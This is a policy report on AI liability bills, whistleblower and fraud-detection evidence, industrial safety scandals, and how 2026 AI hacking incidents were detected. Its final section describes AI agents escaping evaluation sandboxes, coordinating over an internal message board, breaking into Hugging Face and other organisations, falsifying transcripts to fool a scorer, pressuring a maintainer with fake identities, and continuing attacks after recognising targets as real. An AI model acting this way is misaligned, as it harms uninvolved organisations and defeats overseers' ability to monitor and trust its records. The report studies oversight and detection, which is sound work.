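No court appears to have decided whether the allegations about testing are true. Families from as far away as Lebanon have brought similar claims, and on 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that they were still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. A California court has combined one of these suits, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, with a dozen others. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that an April 2026 ruling allowed a related federal suit to continue, but the ruling settled only whether the two cases could run at the same time.

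### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would make such suits easier, but none had become law by late November 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, individuals, groups and attorneys general could sue developers over design flaws, missing warnings, broken promises about a product, or unreasonably dangerous or defective products. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow similar claims, including some based on strict liability. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, adds that the draft would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might include the "solely responsible" clause.

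On 1 October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would address hacking by AI agents. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

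Prison could deter an executive even if the company is too small to pay for a catastrophe. The words "had reason to know" also make it harder for a developer to protect itself by not testing. A developer whose own tests had found strong hacking skills, as OpenAI's did with Astra, could hardly claim ignorance. A developer that ran no such tests might still argue that it had no reason to suspect such skills, but that argument weakens as more rivals' models turn out to be able to hack.

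Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act six days later. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes what is apparently the same bill, a House Democrat's draft from the same day. The provision on third parties matters because an agent can harm a company, such as Hugging Face, that never agreed to use it.

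Trahan's bill and the Hawley–Murphy bill were still proposals on 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. Any such legislation is unlikely to become law while he is in office, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

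Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans, such as Hawley, favour liability, though *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) notes that he is at odds with much of his party. Democrats could also attach liability rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year.

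### Which failures reach a court

Discovery is a powerful way to uncover what a company has concealed. If an attacker used a model to shut down a hospital and the hospital sued, its lawyers could demand every draft of the safety report and question the vice-president who deleted the hospital-network result. But without an attack, the hospital would have no grounds to sue, and the deleted result may stay hidden for years.

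Companies can also keep some of the best evidence out of court. Confidential communications with a lawyer to seek or give legal advice are privileged, so the other side normally can't see them. A developer could have its lawyers commission the review of a serious incident and then claim privilege over the findings. It would still have to hand over the original test logs, but the claimants might not see the frank assessment of what went wrong. Judges can also order both sides to keep trade secrets and other sensitive material confidential.

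Most civil cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms. GM settled with Melton's parents in September 2013, five months before it recalled any cars over the switch. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over another teenager's death, a judge allowed a product-liability claim to proceed, which might have led to a public trial. The company and the family agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. A family may have good reasons to settle, but other users then learn less about the product.

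Lawsuits can reveal a bad safety culture better than most other tools, because lawyers can read years of messages from people who didn't coordinate what they wrote. After the recall, GM hired an outside lawyer to investigate, and he described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. But fear of lawsuits can make a safety culture worse. In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in their reports. An AI developer that gave its engineers similar advice would leave less evidence for auditors and inspectors as well as for opposing lawyers.

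Discovery can produce records that prove a company rushed its testing, but only after someone has been hurt, and only if the missing tests are relevant to the injury. A company that cuts its testing to nine days owes no damages if the model it releases harms no one.

When a model's dangerous capability surprises its developer, there may be no incriminating document to find. Under negligence rules, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, and it might be right. Strict liability would make it pay anyway, which gives it a reason to search harder for such capabilities before release. But if the first sign of the capability is a catastrophe, the lawsuit comes too late to prevent it, and the developer may have no money left to pay the victims.

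## Who detects wrongdoing in other industries

Supporters of protection for AI whistleblowers often cite counts of who exposed thousands of corporate fraud cases. Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective", saying they surface 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. The survey behind these figures did not measure the effect of whistleblower protections or the share of all fraud that is detected.

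### Where the 40 per cent comes from

Ganz and Koch cite a 2018 law-review article that took its figures from a newspaper. The figures match the 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The article attributed 40 per cent of cases to employee tips, but ACFE had counted tips from anyone, including customers, suppliers and anonymous callers. Employees gave about half of the tips, so they exposed about 20 per cent of the cases, only slightly more than internal auditors, who usually work for the company too.

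The survey also counted tips whether or not a law protected the person who gave them, so the 40 per cent would include an employee who told her boss about a colleague's fake invoices.

The latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest fraud each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses but could use fewer than a quarter of them. For a case to be included, the examiner had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible.

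| How the fraud first came to light | 2016 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from anyone | 39.1% | 43% |
| Tips from employees (calculated) | about 20% | about 24% |
| Internal audit | 16.5% | 15% |
| Review by managers | 13.4% | 13% |
| External audit | 3.8% | 2% |

The 24 per cent is 43 per cent multiplied by 55 per cent, the share of tips that came from employees. Another 14 per cent of tips were anonymous. If those all came from employees too, employees' share of cases would be about 30 per cent.

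External auditors check whether the accounts as a whole are accurate, and the median fraud cost $104,000, which is too small to matter in a large company's accounts. This helps explain why they look especially weak at detecting fraud, given that 83 per cent of the victim organisations had their financial statements audited. The results may also understate what outsiders find, since 59 per cent of respondents were in-house examiners and only 2 per cent were external auditors.

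Tips also tend to come late. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with six months for frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring. And many tips never reach the public. Employers referred only 54 per cent of cases to the police, and 35 per cent of those that did not refer a case gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

### Shares and detection rates

Even a correct figure for employee tips would give only their share of detected frauds. Their detection rate, the share of all frauds that they uncover, can be far lower.

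Suppose companies in some industry commit 100 frauds and investigators learn of 30, 13 through tips and 17 through audits and other methods. Tips then account for 43 per cent of detected frauds, as in the ACFE survey, but expose only 13 per cent of all frauds. A survey of investigators can't include the other 70 because nobody has found them.

The share can also move in the opposite direction from the quality of oversight, as two changes to the example show.

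| | Found by tips | Found by other methods | Tips' share of detected frauds | Tips' detection rate | Total detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13 | 17 | 43% | 13% | 30% |
| Companies close their audit departments | 13 | 7 | 65% | 13% | 20% |
| Staff report twice as often | 26 | 17 | 60% | 26% | 43% |

Tips' share of detected fraud rises more when the audit departments close than when the number of reports doubles, even though closing them makes oversight worse. A high share for whistleblowers may therefore mean either that they are good at finding fraud or that everyone else is bad at it. In the AI industry, where audits are new and inspections are rare, insiders would probably account for a high share of detected wrongdoing even if they reported very little.

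The share of frauds detected by tips also doesn't measure how much difference the tips made. A tip may have exposed a fraud only a month before an audit would have, or it may have saved the company from a fraud that nobody else would ever have looked for.

### Frauds against investors

Most cases in the ACFE survey involve someone stealing from or cheating their employer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied cases of companies misleading people outside them, which are closer to what outsiders fear from an AI developer. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that investors brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. Limiting these to American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropping suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly all of the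 companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud, which requires judgement. Many people regard Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, as the whistleblower in that case, but the study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting came first. The study may also undercount employees, because one could have secretly tipped off a reporter or an investor.

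In about 30 per cent of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, investors betting against the shares 14.5 per cent, and the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Employees exposed a smaller share than in the ACFE survey, and one likely reason is that senior managers often run this sort of fraud, so an employee can't simply report it to the boss.

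Auditors had a strong reason to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those who exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' frauds came out another way. This fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of the others. The three rewards that had been settled averaged $46.7 million. Healthcare companies did not face more frivolous suits than other companies, although a common worry is that rewards encourage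 such suits.

The healthcare sample is small, however. The percentages imply that employees exposed seven of about 17 cases, and if they had exposed five, their share would have been 29 per cent. Dyck and colleagues tested whether regulation or flatter management could explain the difference and concluded that neither did. A reward for AI whistleblowers could not work in quite the same way, because the government may have no money to recover from a company that rushed its tests.

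In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation, but the study found no sign that it brought more of them forward. The share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18 per cent before the Act to 13 per cent after it. Among the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

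But employees' share could have fallen without employees reporting less often, because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period. If auditors found enough extra frauds to reach 24 per cent and everyone else found as many as before, the employees' share would drop from 18 to about 15 per cent. The rest of the fall is small, and the sample covers only about two years after the law, so the study provides little evidence about whether protection works.

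### Estimating the frauds nobody found

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to estimate how many frauds go undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron.

After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and investors also searched these companies for similar fraud. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them.

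The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Under these assumptions, the detection rate in normal times is

(share of other companies with an exposed fraud) ÷ (share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud).

If 1 per cent of other companies and 3 per cent of former Andersen clients had an exposed fraud, the detection rate would be one-third. The actual ratio was close to this. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies.

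The best estimate in the published version of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* is that 33 per cent of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. The estimate depends on what counts as fraud, and is 29 per cent for frauds that auditors detect, 34 per cent for accounts that companies had to correct, 47 per cent for securities fraud in general and 52 per cent for cases that led to SEC enforcement. An early draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) put the rate at one quarter. The published version also estimates that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

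The second assumption is almost certainly false, since even hostile scrutiny misses some frauds. If it caught only 80 per cent of them, the detection rate in normal times would be about 26 per cent instead of 33, so the researchers treat 33 per cent as an upper bound.

If the first assumption is wrong, the estimate could instead be too low. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the true detection rate would be about 50 per cent. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Some of those measures count only detected frauds, but others are based on suspicious patterns in the accounts, so the assumption seems reasonable.

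Combining the two studies gives a rough detection rate for employees. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12 per cent. If between 33 and 47 per cent of frauds become known, employees exposed roughly 4 to 6 per cent of all frauds, compared with about 3 per cent for auditors. A regulator who relied on either group would have missed the great majority of frauds.

### From fraud to AI

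Insiders might expose a larger share of AI failures than of frauds because, as Ganz and Koch point out, AI changes quickly and few outsiders understand it or the culture of the companies that build it. Far fewer people outside the industry could make sense of a training log than of a company's ledger. However, the evidence from fraud supports this only where an AI failure resembles a fraud, and the two differ in several ways.

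Because fraud breaks a known rule, a bookkeeper who finds payments to a nonexistent supplier knows that someone is stealing. An engineer who thinks nine days of testing were too few may be seeing something legal, so she is less likely to recognise a failure or to be protected if she reports it.

Fraud also leaves financial records. An investigator can check a tip by comparing invoices with deliveries, and fraud will eventually show up as a discrepancy. Investigators can likewise use calendars and test logs to check a claim that testing was rushed, but no comparable records exist for a bad safety culture.

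Tips usually come after the fraud has happened. A report that comes after 12 months and a loss of $104,000 is still useful, because the company can dismiss the thief, and 44 per cent of victims recover at least some of the money. A report about a dangerous model loses most of its value once the model is released. Fraud surveys don't measure how often insiders prevent harm by reporting early, because they count only frauds that took place.

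The person committing a fraud always knows about it, but an AI model can have a capability that no one knows about. We therefore can't infer from fraud statistics how such a capability would be discovered.

Finally, the employer is the victim in the ACFE survey and usually wants to know about the fraud, since owners and executives committed only 16 per cent of cases. By contrast, an employee who reports that an AI developer is rushing a launch may cost the company billions. The law-review article *A Public Calling for Private Employees* points out that whistleblower protections are strongest when employees help shareholders, for example by reporting embezzlement.

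Concealment is the AI failure most like fraud, because someone knows about it, there is usually an original record to find, and the company may have broken the law. The figures for frauds against investors are probably the best available guide to concealment, and they suggest that much of it would stay hidden.

Scandals over product and plant safety resemble AI oversight problems more closely than embezzlement does. Regulators already supervised the companies in the next three cases, and a different kind of detector exposed the wrongdoing in each. Three cases are too few to show how often each oversight tool works, but they illustrate how some fail.

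### Volkswagen: a test in the wrong place

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the way the steering wheel moved. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

Volkswagen engineers and some of their supervisors had known about the emissions cheating since about 2006. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, some engineers objected, and a manager told them to carry on and not to get caught. None of them seems to have told a regulator for almost nine years.

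The official tests failed because they were standardised and easy to recognise, so the cars would have passed however often regulators repeated them. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. One of the Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed in the laboratory.

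The road test revealed the excess pollution but not the reason for it. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. Regulators then refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed supervisors and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating in September.

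In the Volkswagen case, outsiders found the problem, the threat to withhold approval put pressure on the company, and an insider explained what the software did. AI evaluators who want to catch a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use would similarly need to vary the conditions. But they may not find an insider who can explain the behaviour. People at Volkswagen wrote the software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending or noticing it.

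### TEPCO: a tip that the regulator mishandled

In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector working for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), hid the damage from the government. Plant staff, some managers and people at the contractor knew.

Government inspectors missed the falsification because they relied on records that TEPCO gave them. Outside researchers could not test a reactor the way West Virginia University tested the diesel cars, because they could not buy one. Detection therefore depended on people who had seen the equipment.

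Sugaoka wrote to the Japanese authorities in 2000, eleven years after the inspection and two years after General Electric laid him off. Having no job there to lose may have made it easier for him to speak. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that the regulator gave his name to TEPCO and told the company to inspect its own reactors, instead of sending investigators. The reactors kept running for two more years.

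In August 2002 the regulator finally announced 29 suspected cases of falsification at three plants. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and the company shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. Sugaoka's report was about one steam dryer, but it gave investigators a reason to doubt the other records, which led them to many cases he hadn't known about.

In 2007 TEPCO admitted that it had given the authorities false technical data on about 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002. The two counts may not use the same definition of a case, but much of the falsification was still undiscovered in 2002.

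Of the three cases, TEPCO is probably the most similar to concealment at an AI developer, where outsiders also can't examine an unreleased model without permission. Sugaoka worked for a contractor, as do many of the people who test AI models. Stronger whistleblower protection might have led him to report sooner, but it would not have made the regulator competent.

### Boeing: knowledge that did not stop the aircraft

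Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The crashes exposed the danger, although people at Boeing had known about parts of it for years.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX and published its findings in 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, an automated flight-control system, activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing went ahead with a system that relied on a single sensor.

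The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. These employees had expert knowledge and excellent access. But Boeing still paid them and controlled their careers, and some who knew about the simulator test did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

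Boeing also kept information from the FAA. It admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the officials who decided on pilot training, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. The officials approved training that did not mention MCAS, based on an earlier version of the system that operated in fewer situations. As a result, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

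In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept it running. Stopping the line might not have prevented either crash, since Pierson's warning was about assembly and the official investigations focused mainly on MCAS. But his case shows that a senior employee could report a serious concern to the right person without getting the company to slow down.

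This case is closer to a culture failure than the other two, because the relevant knowledge was divided among pilots, engineers and managers. Stronger whistleblower protection might have led some of them to report what they knew, but someone would still have had to combine the reports. An AI developer whose own staff certified its models for a regulator would probably face the same difficulty, however knowledgeable those staff were.

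After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA probably had better information than a whistleblower could have given it. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, until a second one crashed about three months after the estimate.

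## Who found the AI failures of 2026

Most AI incidents that became public in 2026 happened during tests of hacking skills, when a model attacked a real organisation instead of its practice target. These tests usually run with some safeguards switched off, so a poorly contained model can hurt people who have never used it.

Outsiders learned of some incidents within days and of others after months. The delay is the time someone responsible for the test takes to notice the problem plus the time they then take to tell anyone else. Slow detection suggests poor monitoring, but people who notice a problem and are slow to report it may be concealing it.

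### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

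Most of the agents came from an unreleased research model. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. They reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages, and also used it as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

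OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on the agents' message board to 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. It then restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face three days later.

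OpenAI did not find the agents until an alert on 19 July, after they had attacked the company's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Investigators linked this activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who had attacked it.

The incident was partly a capability surprise, since OpenAI had not prepared for the ways the agents combined their work and chained together previously unknown flaws. It also shows signs of a culture failure. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it more than five weeks before. Warnings can get lost when knowledge is divided like this, but one team's silence and one on-call decision are weak evidence of a habit. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some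 of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Much of the evidence was already in OpenAI's records. When the company reread them after the incident, it found that agents had increasingly searched their surroundings for ways to cheat during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The design of the test was another clue, as ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

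An auditor or embedded evaluator who could read the June security alerts might have found the problem before the break-in. Stronger whistleblower protection would probably have made less difference, because the people who saw the message board in May may not have realised how serious it was. Outside testers could not have helped without access to a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What METR and Redwood found

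Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. Two came from METR, and the third was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

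Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' interest in the scorer also led them to tamper with evidence. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry, in which an agent had disguised the command it ran. All the alterations were small, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. But auditors can no longer assume that transcripts record everything an agent did, and may need to compare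 them with logs that the agent cannot access.

The investigation could not determine why OpenAI took so long to notice. OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earlier warnings during training and the company's own investigation were out of scope. The explanation that its leaders did not know about the message board therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

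METR has since asked for much deeper access in future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that independent researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews would matter most for establishing who knew what. Alabama's attorney general may get answers through a subpoena sent to OpenAI in August. Other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

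### Three breaches in 141,006 test runs

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It told its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. One organisation had not responded by then. The other two had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

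All three happened in tests involving Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs security evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

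Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic found them within a day because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to search for.

A much simpler check could have prevented all three break-ins. If someone at either company had tried to open a web page from the test machines before the first run, they would have found the open connection. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. Auditors reviewing the test procedures could have asked for both.

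The failure doesn't fit any of the four kinds well. It is closest to a capability surprise, because nobody knew of the danger and so nobody could have reported it. But the models' skills were no great surprise, since they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. There is also no sign that Anthropic hid anything or rushed the tests. People at two companies each thought that the machines were offline.

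Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to align its models with human intentions. That is a fair description of the open connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and kept going. Mythos 5 at one point reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the unreleased model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

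### The UK institute's own tests

AISI had a similar incident days after OpenAI's disclosure. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. Either may have noticed the problem before AISI did, though they could not have known it came from a government test.

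On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because AISI had built nothing to watch this evaluation as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, the test might have continued for longer.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Impossible tasks had contributed to OpenAI's incident too. In other AISI runs, however, the agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

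AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. A second testing organisation reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI says it did not expect behaviour this extensive or severe. That makes the incident a capability surprise, though it occurred in an overseer's tests rather than a developer's. AISI might have discovered the danger without involving real people if it had first tested the model for unprompted attacks in a closed simulation, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra.

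### Gemini and a press report

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular and because of unintended internet access. In one test, Gemini guessed a password for a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the other two, it found login details in public repositories and used them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, after learning about the break-in at Hugging Face.

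Google made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But Google did not tell the public until 18 September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report. By then it was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a lapse, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

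Google argued that it had no need to announce the break-ins because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped in each case. It also said its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The argument has some force, since nobody expects a developer to publish every mishap in a test. But a model that guesses its way into someone else's system has already gone too far, and outsiders could not check the claim that Gemini stopped in time.

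Checking the test machines' connections would also have prevented these break-ins. Google or Irregular could have found them in May by reviewing the transcripts.

### Medicare, RubyGems and an unreleased model

An AI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, 72 to 101 days later. The developer could have known in June and kept quiet until then, or found out in September and reported it that day. To tell which, an investigator would need to know when the developer's staff first learned of the entry, and that date is usually in the company's own records. A July search of the developer's transcripts, like Anthropic's, might have found the entry earlier.

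RubyGems noticed the attack on its registry in May but could not tell who was behind it until independent researchers linked it to OpenAI's agents. A record of which agents had internet access and what they did with it could have revealed the source much faster.

In one case an internal test found the problem before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but held it back because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* made this public on 28 September, according to Reuters. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the result, but outsiders still cannot tell how often developers get similar results and release the model anyway.

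Employees who spoke out from October onwards, such as David Robinson and Mikita Balesni, mostly described OpenAI's culture. Their statements could help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't identify a particular hidden incident. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident in September after one of its researchers resigned over safety, but that doesn't show that the resignation prompted the report.

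### The first detectors

The delays in this table run from the first known intrusion or action against outsiders, except where the date is unknown.

| Incident | First detector | Delay until outsiders knew | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | The victim's monitoring | 5 days until the victim's announcement; 10 until OpenAI's admission | Capability surprise, with signs of a culture failure |
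| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic's review, prompted by OpenAI's admission | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Poor containment; closest to a capability surprise |
| AISI's test runs | AISI's security monitoring, possibly after an outside maintainer | 10 days until AISI's public report | Capability surprise |
| Gemini's three breaches | Irregular, the evaluator | About 4 months until the public knew | Poor containment, then partial concealment |
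| Medicare portal | Unclear | 72 to 101 days until the report to the government | Unclear |
| RubyGems | The victim noticed the attack; independent researchers traced it | The victim knew in May; the link to OpenAI came later | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests | Unknown; the press reported it before the planned release | Capability surprise, caught before release |

The discoveries were linked. OpenAI's admission about the break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, and news of the break-in led Irregular to warn Google. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Meta, which disclosed a similar incident, was probably among them. Without the discovery at Hugging Face, several companies might have gone months without looking for similar incidents.

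Victims did not reliably detect the failures either. Hugging Face noticed an attack involving hundreds of agents and dozens of servers, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had missed much smaller attacks. A company may never find out about a single break-in through a weak password unless the developer tells it.

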